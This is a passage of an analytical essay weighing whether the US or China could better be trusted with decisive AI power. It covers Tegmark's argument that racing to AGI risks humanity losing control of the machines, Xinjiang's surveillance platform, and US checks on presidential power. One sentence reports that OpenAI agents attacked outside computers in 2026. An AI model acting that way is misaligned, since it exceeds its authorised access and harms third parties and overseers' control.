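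Any country that was behind in AI would gain from open sharing and rules that bound the leader, so it would probably propose both whether or not it meant to stick to them later. We would learn more about China's intentions if Chinese companies took the lead and still published their best models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions reports that Beijing may soon restrict access to Chinese open-source models, a step that could reflect worry about safety or losing know-how.

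Xi's proposals also promise equality between governments, which is different from equality between people. A rule against interference would protect a small democracy from American pressure and the party from criticism over Xinjiang.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump made the American position sound worse than its supporters do. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) reported that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to manage its bad elements carefully. But he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that might stifle superintelligence, and said the United States would not allow it. If the United States can stop the rest of the world from regulating AI, it is already something like a hegemon.

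The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's Shanghai speech and his proposal for a shared open-source AI community, made at a BRICS summit in New Delhi. In Shenzhen, however, Xi hardly argued the point, perhaps because he did not want a quarrel at a summit he was hosting. His *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026) to the other leaders mentioned AI only as a source of growth that countries should apply widely in an open system. His *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), given the day before, called for an equal and orderly "multipolar world" and for partnerships in AI, again without asking for common rules. He had been more specific a year earlier in South Korea, where his *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II* (2025) proposed the new organisation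 as a source of shared AI strategies, rules and standards.

Washington also has partners. Four days before Trump spoke, the United States and nine other countries, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Beijing sees this as the kind of exclusive group its Initiative condemns. India, at least, seems willing to work with both sides.

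### Chinese theories of just leadership

Some Chinese scholars have asked what would make a leading power legitimate, a question the Chinese government avoids by denying that it wants to lead. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has revived the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", which treats the whole world as one political community. His model is the Zhou dynasty of about three thousand years ago. The Zhou were a small people who could not hold their large territory by force alone, so they had to make membership worthwhile for everyone else. Zhao's system would include every country, so none would be an enemy, and governments would try to reduce hostility before pursuing gains.

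Zhao also has a strict standard for what counts as progress. A change is a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. Under what Zhao calls Confucian improvement, one party may gain only if the others gain too. By that standard, a country with superintelligence would have to make everyone else better off as it made itself better off, not just leave them unharmed.

The difficulty is who would run such a system. Zhao says that *tianxia* would belong to the whole world and not to China, but William Callahan, a scholar of Chinese politics, argued in 2008 that it would replace the old hegemony with a new one that updated China's imperial hierarchy for this century. The Shanghai historian Ge Zhaoguang has objected that the historical *tianxia* ranked civilised insiders above barbarians and often rested on force. Zhao's theory also fits poorly with official policy, since Beijing insists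 on national sovereignty, which he wants to move beyond.

Yan Xuetong, who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes from the ancient philosopher Xunzi a distinction between three kinds of power: humane authority, hegemony and tyranny. A tyrant relies on force and betrays even its friends. A hegemon keeps its word to its allies but applies double standards to everyone else. A humane authority follows the rules it sets for others, so they choose to follow its lead. Yan thinks this kind of authority has to begin with a model at home that people abroad admire.

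This last requirement weakens the claim that repression at home is nobody else's business. China also hasn't always kept its word. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised that Hong Kong would keep its way of life and a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after 1997, but it imposed a national security law there in 2020. The United States broke its word in 2018, when Trump abandoned a nuclear agreement that inspectors said Iran was observing. Yan's theory gives us a reason to want a better leader than either country, but not much reason to prefer China.

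### An AI for whoever holds office

People who trust neither government often argue that it matters less than people think which country gains decisive AI power. They reason that if somebody can control the most powerful AI, it will serve whoever holds office when it arrives, not "democracy" or "the Chinese people". Presidents and party leaders have both spent their careers seeking power, and either would be tempted to use such a system to keep it. If nobody can control the AI, it will serve neither government.

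The first half of this argument holds only if AI gives one person power before anyone else can react. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that judges, journalists and nonprofits could help stop someone who tried to seize power with an early system, though they would need time to act. Some Americans would rather trust the heads of AI companies than either government, but a government that understood such a weapon would probably not leave it in private hands for long.

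The dilemma also rests on the assumption that control over a leader is all or nothing. A president whom courts and generals could stop half the time would be very different from one nobody could stop. Which government holds the power still matters if the chances of stopping its leader differ much between Washington and Beijing.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who has led AI safety research since 2017, concentrates on the other possibility, that nobody will have control. His *The Hopium Wars* (2024) attacks Amodei's plan for an entente on the grounds that it would defeat its own purpose. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. It has four steps:

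1. If the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Each side will then neglect safety in order to win.
3. People will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it.
4. So if either side finishes the race, both sides lose to the machine.

Tegmark calls the race for decisive AI power a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner would end up no better off than the loser. Amodei hopes that an entente could produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when democracy seemed to have won the Cold War. Tegmark expects something closer to Orwell's *1984*, with a machine as Big Brother.

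The argument depends mostly on its third step. Tegmark argues that companies have mainly trained their models not to say bad things, which is different from making them not want bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He doesn't believe companies have secret plans, because a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner knew how to control its system, and so would have a strong reason to share its plan. This is a good argument that no company is hiding a complete solution. It is a weaker argument against partial methods, which companies do publish and which might be enough for some systems. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked outside computers, which shows that control is imperfect today, but not that nobody will improve it in time.

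Instead of AGI, Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, such as medical research or driving. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI developers would have to prove that the risk of losing control was tiny, much as regulators require jet engines to fail less than once in a million hours. The United States and China would set these standards out of self-interest, without having to trust each other, and could then press other countries to do the same. Tegmark thinks it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

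Forgoing AGI would do little to prevent repression. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders insist on controlling it. The surveillance systems and armed drones that Amodei fears could count as tool AI for the same reason, so a party might lock in its power without building AGI.

### How much risk a race could justify

A commenter replying to Tegmark identifies his core disagreement with Amodei as whether loss of control is more likely and worse than permanent dictatorship. The commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5 to 25%, but the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Amodei has not confirmed the second figure. Someone who believed both estimates could reasonably accept a higher risk from AI to reduce the risk of dictatorship.

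Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let an American-led future be worth 100 and loss of control worth 0. Suppose there is a 20% chance of losing control, and an 80% chance that America leads if people keep control. Racing harder would raise that 80% to 90%, but would also make loss of control more likely. How much extra risk would be worth accepting depends on the value of a Chinese-led future:

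| Value of a Chinese-led future | Most extra risk of losing control worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 50 | 4 percentage points |
| 0 | 9 percentage points |

Someone who thinks China would be nearly as good as America should accept almost no extra risk from racing. Someone who thinks Chinese rule would be as bad as losing control of AI could accept about eleven times as much, but even they should refuse to race if it raised the danger by ten points. So people who trust neither government cannot entirely ignore how the two compare. Their case against racing holds only if racing makes AI much less safe or the two governments differ fairly little.

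They also need the race to be avoidable. Another commenter tells Tegmark that the winning move is agreement, which is much harder than not playing. There is some evidence that the race may be avoidable. By mid-2026 Beijing was turning away Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Washington had lifted its ban on them, because it wanted a Chinese chip industry more than immediate computing power. A government that believed it was in a sprint to superintelligence would probably have bought the chips. Distillation also helps Chinese developers keep up, so faster American progress speeds up China, and slowing down might shrink the American lead less than Americans fear. But Tegmark's plan begins with national safety standards, and Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to "anything to control or stifle" the technology would seem to cover them.

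## China's surveillance and repression at home

The fear that AI could make the party-state impossible to remove comes largely from what the Chinese government has done in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. From 2017 the authorities put about a million of them in camps, and police relied on a computer system to choose whom to investigate. Anthropic describes this as repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". If that is right, better AI might allow much more of it. But the campaign also needed an enormous number of officials, and the software was fairly crude.

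### How the Xinjiang platform worked

The system is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor supplied it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a November 2017 copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. They had no password, so they never saw the central system at work.

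The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and devices that recorded the identifying numbers of nearby phones. Petrol stations made drivers swipe their identity cards. When officials visited homes or stopped people in the street, they entered other details by hand, such as height, blood type, religion and the colour of the family car, all linked to the person's identity number.

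The platform then looked for anything unusual, mostly with simple if-then rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, an officer had to find out why. Other triggers included a phone that had disconnected from the network, a long stay abroad, or a relative with a new phone number. Officers also checked phones for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.

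When a household used more electricity than normal, an officer received an alert with the dates and meter readings. The officer questioned the family, chose a reason from a menu, and decided whether the police should investigate further. The menu included new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation". Officers at checkpoints could receive alerts with instructions to collect information about a person, hold the person for interrogation, or make an arrest immediately.

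According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials made the final decisions, and they sent 15,683 of those people, nearly two-thirds, to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He gave them a receipt to show that the app had come with the phone, but soon afterwards they took him to a camp. Another man's identity card kept setting off alarms after his release from detention. When he asked the police whether he should just stay at home, they said that would be better. No Chinese law makes it a crime to use WhatsApp or defines how long is too long to stay abroad. Many of the police surveillance platform's methods appear to violate Chinese law, but no court stopped them.

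### How many people the authorities detained

The Chinese government has never published the number of people held in the Xinjiang camps, so researchers have had to estimate it from small samples and leaks. In 2018 Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD), a network of activists, interviewed eight Uyghurs from eight villages in Kashgar prefecture, who reported that roughly one in ten of their neighbours were in camps. Extrapolating to the whole region, CHRD estimated that about a million people were detained and perhaps two million more were attending compulsory day or evening classes.

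Adrian Zenz, a German anthropologist, started from a leaked table, published by a Uyghur exile television station, that listed 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in spring 2018. He added estimates for the missing counties and arrived at just over a million. In 2019 he raised this to 1.5 million because of satellite images, spending on detention facilities and reports of overcrowding, but he called the new figure speculative.

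These estimates differ partly because they cover different dates, and partly because some include only the camps while others add prisons or even the evening classes. The number of people in the camps on one day is also smaller than the number who ever passed through them. Applying Kashgar's rate to all of Xinjiang may give too high a total, because Kashgar is in the heavily Uyghur south, where the campaign was probably harshest.

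In May 2022, Zenz and several news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker had taken from police computers. The files showed that more than 12% of adults in Konasheher county were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. That is close to what the eight villagers had said, but Konasheher is also in Kashgar, so the figure is weak evidence about the north. A million remains a reasonable estimate, though it could be wrong by several hundred thousand.

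### The UN assessment and China's reply

The Diplomat (2022) lists the police files with four earlier leaks: the China Cables, the Xinjiang Papers, the Karakax List and the Urumqi Police Database. The Karakax List gives officials' reasons for detaining some 300 people, such as wearing a veil, applying for a passport and having too many children. The UN human rights office judged the leaked documents "highly likely to be authentic".

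The UN human rights office began its assessment of Xinjiang after receiving serious allegations from late 2017 onwards (OHCHR, 2022). It published the assessment on 31 August 2022, High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet's last day in office. Investigators had interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been inside the detention facilities as detainees or staff, according to Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* (2022). They found large-scale arbitrary detention at least between 2017 and 2019. The office concluded that this "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *New UN Report Alleges Crimes Against Humanity*, 2022). The office is not a court, and it did not endorse any figure for the number of detainees.

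China responded to the UN report with a long document in which it blamed "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces" and said its policies were for counterterrorism, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. Beijing calls the camps vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated.

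The violence that Beijing cites was real. Riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed about 200 people in 2009, and a bombing at a market there killed dozens in 2014. But the government claimed to have arrested only about 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, a tiny fraction of the number of people held in the camps. The word "terrorism" seems to appear on only one page of the police app. According to CHRD's *Unconscionably Delayed UN Report Rebukes China's False Narrative on Xinjiang* (2022), Beijing did not supply a curriculum for its supposed schools.

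The government seems to have closed or converted many camps, and Associated Press reporters who toured the region in 2021 saw fewer checkpoints. But it also moved many people into the formal prison system. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022) relays the UN's warning that the underlying laws remained in place and imprisonment had increased. Another leaked list, which the Associated Press examined in 2022, suggested that nearly one in 25 people in Konasheher had received a prison sentence on terrorism-related charges. The average sentence was nine years, so many people convicted in 2017 and 2018 are probably still in prison in 2026.

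Evidence from the past two years is thinner because independent investigators cannot work freely in Xinjiang. In January 2026 a group of UN experts said they were still receiving reports of forced labour among Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the government was also building AI to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and in some cases was already testing it. The state is paying for this work because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for such small languages.

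### Police purchases and local protest

We cannot determine from Xinjiang alone how much AI itself strengthens the party, because the camps, police and software arrived together. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this question using nationwide data. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies awarded about 28,000 of these contracts to facial-recognition companies.

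The economists first asked whether unrest led local police to buy more of this technology. They compared each prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, with itself at other times. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as a local economic crisis, could have caused both, they repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest predicted by local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. This gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

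They next asked whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it in restless places, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Instead the economists looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest. Their main estimate is roughly:

*effect of protest weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police facial recognition*

In a prefecture with a stock of facial recognition one standard deviation above the average, the effect would fall by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The cut was at least half when police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Similar technology bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that policing explains the result. Police departments that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

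This is good evidence that AI helped suppress unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The margin of error around the main estimate runs from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half. Nobody controlled the weather, but police chose where to buy the technology, and those places may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

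Surveillance technology also did not prevent China's largest protests in years. In November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, crowds in many cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns. Police later used phone data to trace many of the protesters, but the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks, partly because of the protests.

### Language models for prosecutors, police and censors

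Facial recognition helps police find people, and language models can do some of the work it cannot, such as reading case files and interpreting jokes. Ryan and colleagues rely largely on Chinese tenders, job advertisements and official announcements, in which agencies and companies may exaggerate what their systems can do. The Human Rights Foundation, an American organisation that campaigns against dictatorships, paid for their study.

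Prosecutors in Shanghai began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who disagrees with the model's recommendation to prosecute must explain why and send a form to a superior. Academics who studied an earlier Shanghai system found that prosecutors told defendants what the software recommended but not how accurate it was or what data it used. In Anhui province, officials say a similar system has cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50 to 70%. In Shenzhen, judges use AI to draft judgments, so far only in civil and commercial cases.

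Chinese courts already convicted more than 99% of defendants before these tools were introduced, so Ryan and colleagues see a difference of degree rather than a new kind of threat. The Shanghai approval form may be the more important change, because it makes prosecutors justify leniency, much as the Xinjiang app scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks. So AI can make it harder for officials to quietly refuse orders, long before robots replace them.

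Chinese police are also interested in foreign language models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user with probable links to a Chinese government body had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people by combining transport bookings with police records. OpenAI banned the account. The request is not evidence that anyone built the system.

Chinese censors now use AI systems to scan huge amounts of online material and delete banned posts within seconds. Tencent and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies, sell such systems to smaller firms that the law requires to censor their users. But more than 100 job advertisements showed that companies still need human reviewers to catch satire and coded language, and to read Uyghur and Tibetan. Language models let companies replace accurate information as well as delete it. When researchers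 showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about Xinjiang, it described people holding signs with "incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

### A feared minority or a model for the country

The party's campaign in Xinjiang is better evidence of how it treats a group it fears than of how it would treat everyone if it could. In 2017 it also had the police, cameras and money to build camps in Guangdong or Shanghai, but it didn't, so ability alone cannot explain Xinjiang. The campaign followed years of riots and attacks that convinced Chinese leaders they might lose control of the region. Xi told officials to show "absolutely no mercy" in speeches that later leaked in the Xinjiang Papers.

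This is only partly reassuring, because the party fears many kinds of people. In 1999, after about 10,000 followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong gathered peacefully outside the leaders' compound in Beijing, the party set out to destroy the movement. Most of its followers were Han, China's ethnic majority. Local officials can also put existing technology to new uses. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou switched the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers to red, which stopped them travelling to protest about their frozen savings. After a public outcry, the party punished five of the officials, but Uyghurs seem very unlikely to win a similar correction.

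Extending the Xinjiang system would require little new technology, though labour was a greater obstacle. Human Rights Watch found that police were planning systems with similar basic designs throughout China, and most of the app's triggers were unrelated to ethnicity or religion.

### The people behind the machines

From 2014 the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch local families, and from 2016 they required officials to stay regularly in Muslim homes. The 200,000 amounted to about one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims. Covering all of China at that ratio would take more than 21 million officials, roughly ten times the size of its police force. Even in Xinjiang the work was exhausting, and one official lamented that colleagues' eyes were red from working so hard to keep up with the platform.

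Anthropic's claim about what humans alone could not achieve is doubtful. In February 1944 Soviet troops and secret police deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush in about a week, using trucks, trains and paper lists. With computers, the Chinese authorities could instead be selective, confining one person to a village, keeping another out of shopping centres and letting a third travel to work, so the economy kept running.

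Because the system needed so many people to run it, some of them could refuse. Wang Yongzhi, the party chief of Yarkand county in southern Xinjiang, quietly released more than 7,000 camp inmates. His superiors found out and prosecuted him. In 2017 the party also opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang whom it suspected of lacking commitment to the campaign. Officials' ability to refuse helped thousands of people for a while, but it did not come close to stopping the campaign.

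Better AI could do much of the work that exhausted those officials. A language model can read messages, compare answers from different visits and decide which of a thousand alerts deserve attention. People would still have to make the arrests and guard the camps. The record in Xinjiang supports the prediction that AI will let the same number of officials control more people. It is much weaker evidence that a government could manage without those officials, since no government has tried.

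Cheaper repression would also change whom the party considers worth targeting. In 2017 it reserved its most intensive surveillance for Xinjiang, where it believed it faced an emergency. If surveillance cost a tenth as much, the party might watch labour organisers or unemployed graduates almost as closely. It might also feel safe enough to ease surveillance, but it would no longer need to do so to save money.

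### China's prison population

Some people doubt that China is especially repressive today, because it imprisons a much smaller share of its people than the United States does. They choose this measure because it is hard to manipulate and imprisonment was very common under Stalin and Mao. China officially has about 120 sentenced prisoners per 100,000 people, while the United States has about 540 people per 100,000 in prisons and jails.

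The American figure includes people awaiting trial, while the Chinese figure leaves them out, along with people whom police detain without charge and everyone in the Xinjiang camps. Adding an old official count of 650,000 people in other detention, and a million for the camps at their peak, would bring China to about 240 per 100,000. That is still less than half the American rate, which is a serious mark against the United States.

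But national averages hide large differences between groups. A million detainees out of 13 million Turkic Muslims is about 7,700 per 100,000, some fourteen times the American incarceration rate. In 2022 about 900 of every 100,000 Black Americans were in state or federal prison, nearly five times the rate for white Americans. This is a grave inequality, but the detention rate among Turkic Muslims was more than eight times the rate for Black Americans. American prisoners have usually been charged with a crime and had a lawyer, while most people in the camps had neither a charge nor a lawyer.

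Prison figures also leave out people who obey out of fear. Nor do they measure other restrictions on freedom. China has no legal opposition parties, the government blocks much of the foreign internet, and a household registration system limits migrants' access to schools and services in the cities where they work. Deterrence can even lower the number of prisoners, as with the man who stayed at home to avoid setting off alarms. If AI could identify every potential dissident early enough to frighten them into silence, China's prison population might fall as its people became less free.

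## American democracy since 2024 and the limits on a president with AI

No court stopped the police in Xinjiang, whereas US judges have blocked many of President Trump's actions since he returned to office in January 2025. In November 2026, voters took both chambers of Congress away from his party. But Trump has evaded or removed some of the limits on his power, and until now Congress has done little to defend them. People who would trust America with decisive AI are mostly trusting these limits, so it matters which ones have held and how quickly they worked.

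### Court orders

On 15 March 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, told the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes landed in El Salvador anyway. Another plane that day carried Kilmar Abrego Garcia, although an earlier ruling had forbidden the government to send him there. In April the Supreme Court told the government to help get him back, and in June the government returned him to the United States to face criminal charges.

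*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of political rights by the American organisation Freedom House, cites a July 2025 media investigation into court rulings against the government. The investigation found that officials disobeyed or otherwise resisted more than a third of these rulings, through delay and evasion as well as open defiance. The Supreme Court also let many of the administration's disputed policies stay in force while the lawsuits continued.

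In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers about a year earlier. He called the ruling "terrible" and imposed a new 10% global tariff under another law. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, regard this as circumventing the court. Imposing the new tariff was still milder than ignoring the ruling, because judges could review that tariff too.

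### Congress and the watchdogs

In August 2025 Trump cancelled billions of dollars of foreign aid that Congress had approved. He used a "pocket rescission", in which a president asks Congress to cancel spending so late in the budget year that the money expires before Congress has to answer. No president had done this in about 50 years. The Supreme Court let it go ahead without deciding whether it was legal.

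The Republican majority in Congress rarely objected to Trump's actions. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders, according to Nord and colleagues. A dispute over spending powers and health subsidies shut down much of the government for 43 days.

Trump also removed officials whose job was to check the executive branch from inside. In January 2025 he dismissed 18 inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse in government departments, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. The same month he fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which left the board with too few members to issue rulings for much of the year. In August he fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak job figures.

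### The press

In February 2025 the White House began excluding the Associated Press from presidential events because it would not call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". In July Congress ended federal funding for public broadcasting at the administration's request. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, threatened the licences of companies whose programmes he disliked.

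Trump's pressure on the press seems to have worked best on media owners who needed something from the government. Some media companies that wanted approval for mergers settled lawsuits Trump had brought against them, while others kept fighting him in court. Freedom House reports that assaults on journalists more than doubled to 188 in 2025, mostly around protests over immigration raids, though arrests of journalists fell from about 50 to 35. American newspapers still publish damaging stories about the president every day, including the investigation into his treatment of court orders.

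### Troops and federal agents in cities

In June 2025 Trump stationed National Guard troops in Los Angeles against the wishes of California's governor. He prepared to do the same in Chicago and Portland, but gave up in late December after losing several times in court. Troops stayed in Washington, which is not part of any state, and in Memphis and New Orleans, where the governors had agreed to them.

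However, a president can put armed officers on the streets without using soldiers. Immigration agents are federal employees, and no governor can send them away. In Minnesota in early 2026, they made more than 4,000 arrests, and federal officers shot and killed two people.

### Pooling the government's data

Much of the information that police collected in Xinjiang also exists in America, but it is scattered among tax offices, health programmes, state licensing agencies and private companies. The Privacy Act of 1974 and other laws restrict how agencies can combine it. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos", and the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office under Elon Musk, tried to take control of several agencies' databases.

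Immigration enforcement was an early use. In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to help immigration officers find people they wanted to deport. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. In November a federal judge ruled that the transfer had broken the law on taxpayers' privacy, but the officers had by then had the addresses for three months, and a court cannot easily undo such a disclosure. In April 2025 the immigration agency also hired the software company Palantir, for about $30 million, to build a system for choosing and tracking people to deport.

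American agencies were misusing data before Trump returned to office. The National Security Agency may collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant, which also sweeps up messages from Americans who write to them. A court opinion released in May 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched this collection more than 278,000 times, sometimes for people arrested at protests. Agencies can also get phone-location records without a warrant by buying them from data brokers. According to Freedom House, federal agencies reportedly used administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, on a large scale in 2025 to identify protesters and social media users who opposed immigration enforcement.

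These programmes are still far from China's surveillance in Xinjiang. Americans know about them because judges, journalists and civil-liberties groups exposed them, and some of those people won in court. But if agencies pool the data and keep it, a later president with better AI could use it for other purposes with very little preparation.

### The midterm elections

Trump tried to change how states would run the November 2026 elections. In March 2025 he ordered states to demand proof of citizenship from voters, and in October a federal court permanently blocked the order. He also asked Republican-led states to redraw their congressional districts. Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina did so, hoping to gain about seven seats in the House of Representatives, and Democrats in California drew a map they expected to gain them five.

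The Democrats still won the 2026 midterms easily, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, including seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina. They will have at least 54 of the 100 senators and probably more than 250 of the 435 House members, according to National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026). Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reports an AP poll in which 70% of voters wanted Congress to check the administration.

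Trump said the country had taken a "giant step back in history" (CBS News, *2026 midterm election live updates*, 2026), but that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results" (International Business Times Australia, *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms*, 2026). He did not accept the results in 2020, when he lost the presidency and tried to stay in office. Accepting his party's defeat in 2026 was easier because he remained president.

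From January 2027 the Democrats can investigate the administration, refuse it money and reject its nominees. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Changes in the states may matter nearly as much. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Ohio and Nevada, so fewer governors are likely to agree if a president wants to send troops.

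### How experts score both countries

The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Several of them answer the same detailed questions about each country, such as whether the legislature would investigate illegal acts by the executive. A statistical model then allows for the fact that some experts mark more strictly than others. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the answers like this:

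*index = 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL*

E is an adjusted score for elections and the freedoms they depend on, and L is a score for courts, legislature and civil liberties. Half the weight is on their product, so a country with perfect elections but no other restraints on its government would score only 0.25.

Nord and colleagues report that the United States' V-Dem score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and that its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. In that last year, the score for Congress as a check on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for courts slipped only from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem reassesses elections only in years that have them, so the 2025 score uses its assessment of the 2024 election, and the next edition will include the midterms.

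The United States fell from 84 to 81 out of 100 in Freedom House's ratings, losing one point each on elected officials' control of policy, safeguards against corruption, and people's freedom to express political views without fear. It kept full marks for its national elections and for freedom of assembly. Freedom House gives up to four points on each of 25 questions. Outside analysts propose the scores, and expert advisers and staff then agree on them (Global Democracy Coalition, *Freedom in the World Report 2026*, 2026).

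Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and averages the ratings. Its later surveys in 2025 gave results close to the February one shown here.

| Measure | United States before | United States after | China in recent editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0 to 1) | 0.79 (2023) | 0.57 (2025) | about 0.04 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 9 |
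| Bright Line Watch (0 to 100) | 67 (November 2024) | 55 (February 2025) | not rated |

The United States lost nearly a third of its lead over China in two years by V-Dem's measure, and about a twenty-fifth in one year by Freedom House's. Both organizations still rate the United States far above China.

### Whether the ratings overstate the decline

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy had been declining around the world. Expert ratings showed a decline, but things that anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and how many journalists are in jail, had changed little on average. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become gloomier, perhaps because of heavy news coverage of threats to democracy, and might now give lower ratings for the same behaviour.

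In a reply the same year, Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers argued that countable facts miss much of what modern rulers do, since a government can weaken courts or frighten broadcasters without cancelling an election or jailing a reporter. They also looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic and found few.

Little and Meng studied the world average before Trump's second term, so their findings don't show that the recent American decline is imaginary, but their worry does apply to it. Many of the experts work at universities whose funding Trump has cut, and Freedom House lost much of its own government money in 2025. The midterms also look good by Little and Meng's standard, since the ruling party lost badly and its leader accepted the result. But the dismissals, the cancelled aid and the troops in Los Angeles are documented facts that don't depend on anyone's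 rating. American checks on power have clearly weakened since 2024, but it is much less clear that they weakened by a quarter in 2025, as V-Dem's index implies.

### Which limits would bind a president with decisive AI

Replacing officials with AI would weaken most of these limits. Judges depend on marshals who belong to the Justice Department to enforce their orders, and reporters need insiders who will talk to them. The AI might also monitor the few remaining officials.

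If an AI lead became decisive within months, checks on the president would be too slow even if every official behaved well. The dispute over troops in Los Angeles lasted about six months before Trump gave up, the ruling on tax records took about seven months, and the ruling on tariffs took about a year.

Congress's control of money would probably last longer. AI may replace clerks and soldiers, but somebody still has to pay for its data centres, chips and electricity. Congress can refuse to provide the money without overriding a veto, because either chamber can block a spending bill. But this is also the power Trump has challenged most directly, by withholding money Congress had approved and spending money it had not.

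The states are harder to control because there are so many of them. They have their own police, and thousands of local offices run American elections. A president would have to take over or defeat many separate organisations to stop a national election. Decisive AI might make that possible, but a somewhat weaker system might not.

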